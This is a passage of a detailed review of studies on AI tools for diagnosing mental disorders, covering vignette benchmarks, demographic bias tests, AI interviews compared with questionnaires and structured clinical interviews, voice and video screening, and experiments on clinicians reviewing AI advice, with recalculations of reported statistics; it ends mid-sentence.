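Another way to tie a model to the DSM is to have it look up symptoms. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, March 2026) describes a tool that does this. Five research assistants first copied the diagnostic criteria and related text for each disorder word for word from the DSM-5-TR into a database.

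When a clinician types in a description, GPT-3.5 lists the symptoms in it. The software converts each symptom into a vector, a string of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings, and retrieves the 10 to 30 closest entries in the database. GPT-3.5 then checks which entries match, so that "denies hearing voices" doesn't count as hearing voices. Finally, the software ranks the disorders linked to the matching entries.

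Wang and Jiang compared CapyEngine with ChatGPT-4o and three clinicians, one of them a trainee, on 35 questions from American medical and psychology licensing exams. They removed the multiple-choice options and collected a list of possible diagnoses from each.

| | Right answer in top 10 | In top 5 | Listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Clinicians | 83% | 83% | 57% |
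| CapyEngine | 63% | 57% | 49% |

ChatGPT-4o's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because each list of ten diagnoses included nine wrong ones. Its poor score for putting the right diagnosis first is also hard to interpret, because the prompt asked for the "top ten potential diagnoses" without explicitly asking for them in order. With only 35 questions, any of the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

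CapyEngine ran on a much older model than the system it was compared with, so its low scores don't show that looking symptoms up is a bad idea. Wang and Jiang also point out that it relied mainly on symptoms and made little use of age, duration, substance use or laboratory results. The exam could barely test the physical side of diagnosis anyway, because the researchers had left out questions that required extensive medical knowledge.

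Seven clinicians and trainees who tried the tool liked being reminded of rare disorders and thought it might cut the time they spent on a diagnosis from an hour to two minutes. But the tool's first suggestion was wrong for about half of the exam questions, and two minutes with a patient is not enough time to discover such an error.

### When the deciding fact is missing

Teaching cases usually include the fact that settles the diagnosis. In *MentalBench*, Song, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested AI diagnosis when that fact is missing. They worked with a psychiatrist to encode the DSM-5 rules for 23 disorders, then used language models to turn those rules into 24,750 invented cases, each with four possible answers.

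On complete, chart-style summaries, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each correct about 94% of the time. Their accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points when the patient told the story informally and left things out. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters fell by nearly 11 points on average, which matters to clinics that want to run a small model on their own computers for privacy.

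The harder cases fitted two disorders. In some of them, the researchers left out the fact that would separate the two, so the right answer was to name both. GPT-5.1 named both in 22% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 15% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 35%. When the models failed, it was mostly because they chose just one. When the case included the deciding fact, the three models were right 60–75% of the time.

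The older GPT-4o got 40% of the ambiguous cases and 48% of the resolved ones right. Newer models therefore seem to commit to a single diagnosis more readily. This helps reduce overdiagnosis, but a reviewer may see one confident answer when the patient should be asked more. Clinicians also write down working diagnoses, but they usually know what they still have to ask.

Models can be more cautious if the task allows it. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, published in July 2026, ten models rated 100 symptoms and signs from transcripts of three simulated interviews, and could mark any of them as impossible to assess. They did so more often than the 108 early-career clinicians who watched recordings of the interviews, even for symptoms that could be judged from the transcript alone. The clinicians were more likely to infer symptoms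 that weren't there. The best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with an expert panel on 72% of the ratings, which put them ahead of about 64% of the clinicians.

*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to gather the facts by questioning a simulated patient. Each patient had a hidden profile from the MentalBench material and revealed only what a question targeted. Across 345 patients, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 reached the right diagnosis 70–77% of the time. The format differs too much from MentalBench for an exact comparison, but these newer models did clearly worse than their predecessors had with complete charts. The newer models tended to drop plausible alternatives before they had the evidence to exclude them.

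Two weaker open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, made wrong diagnoses in 19% and 30% of interviews, respectively, that were supported by the evidence they had collected. Reviewers would find these errors especially hard to catch from a transcript because the patient's answers fit the diagnosis. They would have to notice which questions the model never asked.

### Changing only who the patient is

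To test for bias, researchers keep the clinical facts the same and change the patient's name, pronouns or background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Pendse and colleagues did this for 39 demographic groups in 97 psychiatric training cases. They also compared the AI's answers with each case's known diagnosis, according to *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026). This comparison shows whether a changed answer is also a worse one.

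In *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of general medicine, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added six demographic labels to medical exam questions and found that the answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). Even the most accurate model, MedGemma 27B, changed 16% of its answers. Some of these changes may come from the ordinary inconsistency of language models rather than bias, and a few may be reasonable, since some illnesses are more common in certain groups.

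Results from emergency triage are more worrying. In one audit summarised in the pain management paper, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Another, which checked decisions against what later happened to patients, found harmful changes in priority when the file mentioned a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. A wrong psychiatric diagnosis could therefore affect how a model later triages the same person for chest pain.

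Swapping labels can't detect every kind of bias. The case is still written in a clinician's words, so the test doesn't show whether a model misunderstands people who describe distress in a dialect or a second language.

### What a good score on written cases is worth

Before a model reads a vignette, someone has already interviewed the patient, decided which details matter and left out most of the rest. Sarma told PsyPost that diagnosing vignettes is much easier than diagnosing patients and that he would expect much worse results in practice. A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one, because a model that overdiagnoses when given all the relevant facts will probably also overdiagnose in a clinic, while a model that scores well may still fail to obtain those facts from a patient.

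Each written case also has an agreed diagnosis, which the DSM-5 field trials showed real patients often lack. People who write teaching cases tend to choose patients who illustrate a disorder well, so tests on these cases may leave out much of the disagreement that a reviewer would have to settle.

Nearly all the cases in these tests also describe people who are ill. In Sarma's follow-up, 105 of the 106 cases had at least one diagnosis, so o3-pro's 76% doesn't show how far a worried but healthy person can trust the model's suggestions. Testing that would require many cases of people with ordinary grief, stress or tiredness.

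Published cases may also be in a model's training data. Wang and Jiang raise this possibility for ChatGPT-4o, and at least one of their exam questions looks old, because its options include "ego-dystonic homosexuality", which the American Psychiatric Association removed from the DSM in 1987. Sarma tested for memorisation by giving each model the opening of a case and asking it to continue word for word. No model reproduced a single sentence exactly, which makes rote recall unlikely, though a model could still have learned the diagnosis from a discussion of the case.

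Invented patients avoid that problem, but every DIPSY patient meets the full criteria for one target disorder, whereas about 40% of the cases in the DSM teaching book have two or more diagnoses. The models tested in DIPSY are also no longer the newest, since Shin and colleagues used a newer one, GPT 5.6 Terra, to play the patient. Newer models may well score higher.

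## Studies with patients: AI interviews against questionnaires and clinicians

Written cases include a diagnosis, but researchers who test an AI interview on real people must determine who has a disorder in some other way. They use participants' own reports, a questionnaire, a psychiatrist's opinion or a structured diagnostic interview, and the choice strongly affects their results.

### An AI interview for nine disorders

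Sikström and colleagues, most of them at Lund University in Sweden, relied on participants' own reports of their diagnoses. They had earlier recruited 550 people through the online research platform Prolific, with 50 for each of nine disorders and 100 healthy controls. They contacted these people again for the AI interview and ended up with 303, including 55 healthy controls. Participants could type or speak their answers.

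The model first formed a hypothesis and then checked it against the DSM-5 criteria. In a third phase, hidden from participants, it estimated how likely each disorder was, and the researchers counted estimates of 50% or more as positive.

They compared these results with an established questionnaire for each disorder, such as the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, using the usual cut-offs. Participants had filled in the questionnaires during the earlier study, so the two methods assessed the same people at different times. The reference standard was participants' own report of a current diagnosis from a clinician.

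The table gives the published results, except for the last column, which shows the kappa that the AI's sensitivity and specificity imply.

| Disorder | People reporting it | AI: sensitivity / specificity | Questionnaire: sensitivity / specificity | AI's published kappa | AI's recalculated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 193 | 74% / 45% | 66% / 43% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Generalised anxiety | 186 | 63% / 39% | 66% / 47% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
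| Post-traumatic stress | 98 | 75% / 72% | 69% / 60% | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| ADHD | 57 | 82% / 80% | 81% / 80% | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Bipolar disorder | 45 | 79% / 78% | 68% / 64% | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Obsessive-compulsive | 32 | 89% / 88% | 57% / 52% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Eating disorder | 32 | 85% / 84% | 81% / 79% | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Autism | 31 | 90% / 90% | 54% / 49% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Substance use | 31 | 77% / 76% | 78% / 75% | 0.77 | 0.29 |

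The AI did much better than the questionnaires for obsessive-compulsive disorder and autism, but the questionnaires did surprisingly badly for both. Flagging 54% of people at random would catch 54% of those with autism and clear 46% of those without it, while the autism questionnaire cleared 49%. An established questionnaire should do better, so there may be a problem with the reference standard or the calculations.

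For generalised anxiety, the AI did little better than chance. Sikström and colleagues suggest that it may have under-reported depression and anxiety when another disorder dominated the conversation. That could explain missed cases, but not why the AI also flagged 61% of the people who had not reported an anxiety diagnosis. Either many of them had undiagnosed anxiety or the AI was overdiagnosing, as chatbots do when given written cases.

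### Checking the published agreement

The published kappa for obsessive-compulsive disorder is 0.89, which would be close to perfect agreement. The study's own sensitivity and specificity don't support it. Of the 303 participants, 32 reported the disorder and 271 did not:

- The AI correctly flagged 0.89 × 32, or about 28 people.
- It wrongly flagged 0.12 × 271, or about 33 people.
- It was therefore right about roughly 267 of the 303, which is 88% raw agreement.
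- Since it flagged 20% of people and 11% had the diagnosis, chance alone would produce about 74% agreement.
- Kappa is then (0.881 − 0.736) / (1 − 0.736), or about 0.55.

Of the 61 people the AI flagged, 28 had reported the disorder, a positive predictive value of about 46%.

The published kappa of 0.89 is very close to the raw agreement of 88%, and for six other disorders in the table the two figures are within 0.01 of each other. The researchers most likely reported raw agreement as kappa, though depression and anxiety don't fit this pattern. The sensitivities and specificities may contain errors too. In those seven disorders, the AI's sensitivity and specificity never differ by more than three percentage points, and there is no reason to expect such a close match with a fixed 50% threshold. Errors in these figures would make the recalculated kappas wrong as well.

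The recalculation doesn't remove the AI's advantage for obsessive-compulsive disorder, because the questionnaire's kappa falls to about 0.03.

It is also unclear how many advantages the researchers found. In the results section, Sikström and colleagues report no significant difference from the questionnaires except for eating disorders, and that difference disappeared when they corrected for multiple comparisons. In the discussion, they claim higher agreement for depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism and bipolar disorder. Their table of p-values is closer to the discussion. The differences for obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism and bipolar disorder would remain significant after the correction, but not the one for depression, and the one for eating disorders isn't significant even without it. The researchers offer their numerical data on request, so someone could resolve the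 discrepancy.

The press coverage made stronger claims. Neuroscience News' *AI Interviews Outperform Standard Mental Health Rating Scales*, which is based on material from Lund University, reports that the AI did better in eight of nine disorders. In the published agreement figures, the AI did better in six, tied in two and did worse in one. The article also describes the participants' conditions as "confirmed", although nobody in the study checked them. It does disclose that Sikström founded the company behind the tool.

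### Separating depression from anxiety

Sikström and colleagues also compared how well each method tells disorders apart. PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores correlated at 0.79, so people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other, which is little help to a clinician deciding between depression and anxiety. The AI's likelihoods for the two disorders correlated at only 0.23. The researchers count this as a strength because the participants' reported diagnoses correlated at 0.44, so the questionnaires seem to exaggerate the overlap.

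But 0.23 is also well below 0.44, so the AI may understate the overlap. Of the 248 participants with a disorder, 193 reported depression and 186 reported anxiety, so at least 131 reported both. An interview that picks one hypothesis and then checks its criteria can easily miss a second disorder. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because yes-or-no diagnoses usually correlate less strongly than the graded severity behind them, so 0.44 probably understates the real overlap. A clinician who reviews this tool's output should ask about anxiety when it reports only depression, and vice versa.

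### The trouble with a remembered diagnosis

People can misremember a diagnosis or misunderstand what a doctor told them, and the doctor may have been wrong. Some of these errors would affect the AI and the questionnaires equally, but others favour the AI. Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that a few participants may have told the AI their diagnosis. A model can identify a disorder from a statement such as "I was diagnosed with OCD in 2015" without assessing any symptoms, while a questionnaire gives participants nowhere to write this.

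Treatment creates a similar problem. Someone whose compulsions have faded with therapy may answer a questionnaire about current symptoms truthfully and score low, which counts as a miss in the study. An interview that covers the person's history is more likely to match the old diagnosis.

The reference standard can also make the AI look worse than it is. If the AI correctly found bipolar disorder in someone whose doctors had missed it, the researchers would count a false positive. When nobody has examined the participants, the researchers can't tell these cases from real mistakes.

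### Questionnaires as the standard

Comparing an AI interview with a questionnaire avoids relying on memory. *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the chatbot's PHQ-9 scores with those from the ordinary form. The earlier preprint, *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot*, gives an agreement coefficient of 0.91 out of 1. On the ordinary form, 39 of the 132 participants scored 10 or more, but comparing the two sets of scores can't show how many of them were depressed.

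Using a questionnaire as the reference standard can even make an accurate AI interview look poor. In a sample of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression, an AI interview that made no errors would flag exactly those 100. The PHQ-9, with its pooled sensitivity and specificity of 85%, would flag 220 people, only 85 of them depressed. The AI would have flagged only those 85 of the 220, so researchers who treated the PHQ-9 as correct would report the AI's sensitivity as 39% instead of 100%.

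Some researchers try to fix this by having clinicians examine only the disagreements. UT Austin's *AI App Proves Equal to Standard Mental Health Questionnaires in Assessing Depression* describes a study of 400 people who talked to a chatbot from the company Aiberry, which scored their words, voices and facial expressions. When the chatbot's score differed meaningfully from a questionnaire's, clinicians judged which was more accurate without knowing which was the chatbot's. They generally agreed with the chatbot.

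This procedure can't detect errors that both tools make. Someone who hides symptoms from the chatbot will probably hide them on the form too. Both scores then come out low, no clinician looks at the case, and the missed depression counts as agreement. Checking a random sample of the cases where the tools agreed would have given some idea of how often this happened.

### A chatbot version of the Beck questionnaire

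Jin and colleagues tested their chatbot against a better reference standard, a psychiatrist's diagnosis. The chatbot asks set questions based on the Beck Depression Inventory Fast Screen. They recruited people at a psychological centre in Zhengzhou, China, after the psychiatrist on duty had made a diagnosis. Participants returned within 48 hours to complete both the chatbot interview and the PHQ-9, in varied order. The assistants who ran the sessions didn't know the diagnoses.

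Of the 115 participants, 28 had depression. At the cut-off that worked best for each tool, the results were:

| | Depressed people found | Other people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (3 or more) | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 10 of 87 (11.5%) |
| PHQ-9 (5 or more) | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 12 of 87 (13.8%) |

With only 28 cases, these sensitivities are very uncertain. The 95% range is about 73% to 96% for the chatbot and 53% to 85% for the PHQ-9. In the best case for the chatbot, it found everyone the PHQ-9 found, plus five more. Even then, if the two tools were equally sensitive, all five differences would favour the same tool about one time in 16.

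The abstract of Jin and colleagues' paper overstates the chatbot's advantage over the PHQ-9. It reports 88.7% agreement with the psychiatrist's diagnosis for the chatbot and 71.4% for the PHQ-9, but 71.4% is the PHQ-9's sensitivity. Based on the table above, the PHQ-9's agreement was 95 out of 115, or 82.6%. The reported kappas, 0.72 for the chatbot and 0.55 for the PHQ-9, are consistent with agreement of 88.7% and 82.6%.

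The results also depend heavily on the cut-off. At the Beck questionnaire's usual cut-off of 4, the chatbot would have identified 22 of the 28 depressed participants and wrongly flagged only 2 of the other 87. The PHQ-9 did much worse here than in the pooled studies. Half of the depressed participants scored 6 or less, and at a cut-off of 9 it would have identified only 7 of the 28.

One reason may be that the study left out people with severe depression. The centre had diagnosed 49 people with depression, but the researchers did not invite the 12 with severe depression because they had no evidence that the chatbot was safe for them. Others couldn't use the keyboard, withdrew or had technical problems. Severe depression is usually the easiest kind to detect, so leaving it out probably lowered the sensitivity of both tools. It also means that the study provides little evidence of how the chatbot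 would respond to someone who is suicidal.

The researchers may have made the test easier by excluding anyone whose main diagnosis was a different mental disorder, so the chatbot never had to distinguish depression from an anxiety disorder or bipolar disorder. In a psychiatric clinic, more than 11.5% of people without depression would probably screen positive.

It is also unclear whether the conversation itself helped. The two tools ask different questions, so the Beck items may suit this group better than the PHQ-9 items do. Giving this group the Beck questionnaire on paper would have tested this, but the researchers gave it only to a separate group of students, to compare their satisfaction with each version. The students slightly preferred the chatbot.

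### Psychologists reading the AI's transcript

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, used a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to interview adult volunteers in Iran. They randomly assigned each volunteer to either the model with a plain prompt or a version called PsyCIRA, which also had a private notepad, 60 written interviewing skills and access to the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual. After each interview, a second AI program read the transcript and either suggested up to three disorders or declined to suggest any.

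For the reference standard, two psychologists read each of the 101 transcripts without knowing which interviewer had produced it or what the AI had concluded. They thought 43 transcripts supported a diagnosis and 58 did not.

The psychologists saw too little evidence for a disorder in those 58 transcripts, which makes them a useful test of overdiagnosis, because most written cases describe people who are ill. With a plain prompt, the diagnostic program suggested a disorder for 31 of the 58. A more elaborate version, which first had to list the evidence for and against each disorder, still did so for 19, about a third. The program was better at finding the right disorder. When the psychologists made a diagnosis, the elaborate version included it among its suggestions in 37 of 43 cases, and the plain version in 36.

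The complete system's decision about whether to suggest anything matched the psychologists' in 79.6% of its interviews, compared with 65.4% for the version that used only plain prompting. With about 50 people in each group, chance could explain that difference.

The psychologists rated PsyCIRA's rapport higher than the plain interviewer's, but its diagnostic questioning slightly lower, at 3.53 against 3.68 out of 5. They also had concerns about how it handled crises in two of its 49 interviews.

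The main weakness of this design, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, is that the psychologists had only the AI's transcript. If the AI never asked a depressed person about past mania, neither the diagnostic program nor the psychologists could detect bipolar disorder, and they would all agree on the wrong diagnosis. The study therefore tests how well the AI interprets an interview, and only indirectly whether it asked the right questions.

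### Testing models against a structured interview

The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM Disorders (SCID) gives researchers a stronger reference standard. A trained clinician asks set questions about each criterion and follows up where necessary. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models against SCID diagnoses, using interviews with 555 people. A human interviewer asked them about stressful experiences, coping and support, but not directly about symptoms. The models only read the transcripts and answered yes or no for each disorder.

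Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%, but the 86% is much less impressive when compared with the accuracy of giving everyone the same answer.

| Diagnosis | Share of people who had it | Accuracy of giving everyone the same answer | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27% | 73% | 72% |
| Major depression | 15% | 85% | 86% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 23% | 77% | 81% |
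| Any current disorder | 52% | 52% | 65% |

The models were still more useful than always answering "no", which would find nobody with depression. The reported correlation between their answers and the SCID diagnoses ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The models were mostly small or older and worked from conversations that included no questions about symptoms, so a current model that conducted its own interview might do a lot better.

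Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues also investigated why one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, missed cases. They counted the words about symptoms, impairment and "protective" factors, such as coping well or having supportive friends, in the model's short explanations. When the model missed an anxiety disorder, its explanation contained more symptom words and more protective words than when it found one. The researchers conclude that the model detected the symptoms but gave them less weight because the person seemed to be coping.

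That is plausible, since people with anxiety disorders often hold down jobs and have friends. But the word counts may be misleading. The sample explanation in the paper's appendix includes the phrase "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness", which contains three symptom words but describes no symptoms. Unless the researchers excluded such phrases, explanations for a "no" would contain many symptom words. This would also explain why they found that more symptom words went with fewer positive answers for each specific disorder.

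Transcripts of more focused interviews seem to give better results. *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that researchers at Oxford and King's College London tested 11 models on transcripts of interviews that clinicians use to assess the risk of psychosis. Some of the models identified people at risk with about 80% accuracy. In both studies, however, a person had asked the questions.

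### Listening to voices and watching faces

Speech tools analyse how someone talks, so they don't depend on asking the right questions. Mazur tested Kintsugi's voice tool against the PHQ-9 in adults recruited through sites such as Reddit, Craigslist and Facebook.

Kintsugi then ran a stronger trial, a double-blind study that compared its tool with SCID interviews. Its founder, Grace Chang, describes the study in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides on the FDA's website. The comparison is the right kind, but the slides give only a hypothetical lower bound of 75% each for sensitivity and specificity, not measured values. According to the slides, 35% of results would be indeterminate.

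Researchers often leave out indeterminate results when they calculate accuracy. If 35 of every 100 depressed people get no result and the tool finds 75% of the rest, it finds only about 49 of the 100. Chang argues that this would still be a great improvement, since doctors screen for mental health problems in fewer than 4% of American primary care visits. That is a fair argument for using the tool as an extra prompt, but a clinic would still need a plan for patients without a result.

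The slides also give the SCID a kappa of 0.28. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials had that level of agreement on major depression, but they did not use the SCID. If the slides took the figure from those trials, they make the reference standard look less reliable than the evidence shows.

Chang later announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company was closing and would release its core work publicly. Other researchers can therefore test the technology on new groups of patients. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026), in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, emphasise that the value of such tools depends not only on predictive accuracy but also on how researchers get people to speak, how they define the condition, and whether the results hold up outside the original data.

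Language analysis has shown some promise for other conditions. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a model that identified post-traumatic stress disorder from women's accounts of giving birth, with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity. It also covers a study in which language models matched experts at rating how coherent people's speech was, though the ratings varied between runs. Averaging several runs is an easy way to reduce that variation.

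Video analysis is a more speculative approach. Zhu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales*, tested software that looks for tiny head movements in a one-minute video. Two psychiatrists separately interviewed each of 98 outpatients in Shenzhen, and a senior colleague settled any disagreements. The software found 95.9% of the patients at risk of depression, while a 20-item questionnaire found 83.6%.

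Those percentages match 70 and 61 patients out of 73, so about three-quarters of the sample would have counted as depressed. Flagging all 98 patients would have found every depressed patient, so the sensitivity means little without the specificity, which is missing from the abstract. The questionnaire was better at sorting patients by severity. About 77% of the patients were aged 12 to 18, and at least one of the researchers works for the company that developed the software.

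### What a decisive study would look like

None of these teams had an AI interview patients and then compared its conclusions with those of a clinician who separately gave the same patients a structured interview. The parts of that design appear in separate studies. Sikström and colleagues used a live AI interview, Jin and colleagues had diagnoses made before anyone used the chatbot, and Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues used the SCID, a structured interview.

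A decisive study would combine these parts in a clinic where people would use the tool. Researchers would invite patients in the order they arrive, including those with severe illness, with several disorders or with none. Each patient would have the AI interview, the usual questionnaires and a SCID within a few days, in random order. The clinician giving the SCID would not see the AI's output, but could look at medical records and talk to relatives, because without that information the clinician might miss the same things as the AI.

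A second clinician should repeat the SCID with some of the patients, because structured interviews are imperfect. NovoPsych's *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*, a page from a company that sells assessment software, describes a recent meta-analysis that found such interviews only moderately reliable. The second interviews would show how much agreement is realistic. A kappa of 0.55 for the AI would be about as good as possible if two clinicians reached 0.60, but poor if they reached 0.90.

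Researchers should fix the model, prompt and cut-offs before they start, and count everybody in the results, including people who gave up, got no result or had their interview stopped by the software for safety reasons. Mohammadi and colleagues excluded four interviews that ended early for safety reasons. That is understandable in a feasibility study, but a clinic would have to follow up with those four people.

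Such a study would be large. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points either way, researchers need roughly 196 people who have the disorder:

n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

If 10% of the clinic's patients have major depression, the study would need about 1,960 patients, and more for rarer disorders. Researchers could save time by giving the SCID to everyone whom the AI or a questionnaire flags, but to only a random fifth of the others, and then counting each of those others five times. Unlike the Aiberry procedure, this would reveal cases that both tools miss, though the estimate of how many would be less precise than if every patient were given the SCID.

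If the developer replaces the model in the meantime, the researchers could run the new model on the saved transcripts to see whether it reaches better conclusions. But the new model would also ask different questions, and testing those requires new patients.

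## Experiments on clinicians who review AI output

Reviewers can add errors as well as remove them, so the value of review depends on how often they do each. Researchers have measured both, mostly in general medicine and almost always using written cases.

### When review reduces errors

Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the share of patients with a wrong result is:

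final error = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*o*

The first part is the tool's mistakes the reviewer misses, and the second is the mistakes the reviewer adds. Review therefore reduces errors only when *a* × *d* is greater than (1 − *a*) × *o*.

Suppose a tool is wrong about 20% of patients, and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes but overturns 5% of its correct outputs. The final error rate is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.14, so review cuts the number of wrong results from 20 to 14 per 100 patients.

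Suppose the clinic buys a better tool that is wrong only 5% of the time. Its remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely finds one may read less carefully. If the reviewer now corrects 30% of mistakes and still overturns 5% of correct outputs, the final error rate is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.08, compared with 0.05 without review.

Rearranging the inequality gives the error rate above which review helps:

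*a* > *o* / (*o* + *d*)

For the first reviewer this is about 9%, and for the second about 14%.

The formula counts all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. A clinic might accept several needless referrals to avoid missing one person with bipolar disorder, so it should do the calculation separately for missed and false diagnoses. The formula also compares reviewed output with unreviewed output. If the clinic's alternative is a clinician working without AI, it should compare the final error rate with that clinician's error rate, which can give the opposite answer.

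### Experiments in mental health

The largest of the mental health experiments described here was about treatment rather than diagnosis. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation, which was good in two-thirds of those cases and bad in the rest. One bad recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease. The researchers made up the recommendations but presented them as the output of machine-learning models. Five experts scored each drug for each patient, from 0 for the worst choices to 1 for the best.

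The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with good advice and 0.299 with bad advice. Only the drop with bad advice was statistically significant. Overall, they did no better with advice than without it, although someone who always followed the advice would have scored 0.667.

Bad advice did some harm, but the clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice. The experiment doesn't show that they should have trusted the advice, or that a real tool would beat psychiatrists, because the researchers decided in advance how often the advice would be right. They also presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn which model to trust. Several antidepressants are often reasonable for the same patient, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with the experts, not only poor choices.

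The clinicians were about as confident with bad advice as with good advice or none. A service therefore can't rely on reviewers to notice when a tool has misled them.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied a task closer to diagnosis. Their software underlines sentences in a child's records that match the DSM criteria for autism, then suggests whether the child meets them. They asked 21 paediatric clinicians and trainees whether they would refer each of four children for an autism evaluation, and gave each participant the software for two of the children.

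Participants made the right decision 57% of the time with the software and 67% of the time without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When using the software, they were right in 20 of the 32 decisions where its suggestion was correct and 4 of the 10 where it was wrong. In those 10 decisions, fully trained clinicians were right in four of six and trainees in none of four. These counts are far too small to give reliable rates.

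In one case, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, and the software wrongly suggested that the child did not. Two of the six participants who saw this suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who worked without the software.

Psychiatrists can also be too suspicious of AI. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, showed 83 Canadian psychiatrists, more than half still in training, summaries of clinical notes and treatment recommendations for an invented patient. All saw the same material, but the researchers told half that it came from AI and half that the patient's psychiatrist had written it. On a five-point scale, the psychiatrists rated good recommendations 3.13 on average if they thought AI had produced them and 3.61 if they thought a colleague had. Both groups rated bad recommendations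 low, at 1.75 and 1.86.

This kind of distrust could make review worse, because it lowered the psychiatrists' opinion of good advice without making them noticeably better at spotting bad advice. But the study measured their ratings rather than their decisions, which can differ. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

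Maslej and colleagues also found that poor summaries were harder to recognise than poor recommendations. The psychiatrists rated poor recommendations 1.6 points lower than good ones, but poor summaries only about 0.65 points lower. One poor summary left out the patient's side effects and major sources of stress. Psychiatrists can judge a recommendation against treatment guidelines, but they may disagree about what a summary should include.

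There is little experimental evidence on how psychologists review AI output. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) built a dashboard for reviewing AI estimates of depression and post-traumatic stress and tested it with 480,000 simulated reviews. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's estimates by 23%. But the researchers had programmed how likely the simulated psychologists were to accept an estimate, so the result doesn't show how often real psychologists would catch a mistake.

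### Deliberately wrong advice in general medicine

Trials in other branches of medicine show automation bias more clearly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them.

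*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested the first form with a language model. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

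That is an average over all six cases. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases with errors, it lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and evaluate AI.

In an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy was about 73% without AI and 61.7% with systematically biased AI predictions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

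*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists had even more trouble. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

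### What happens with a model's own mistakes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the mistakes a model actually makes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a model's own answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, with passages from its sources, and could change their own.

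The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the AI clearly helped them. But CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so simply accepting its answers would have produced fewer errors. The counts in the paper show why:

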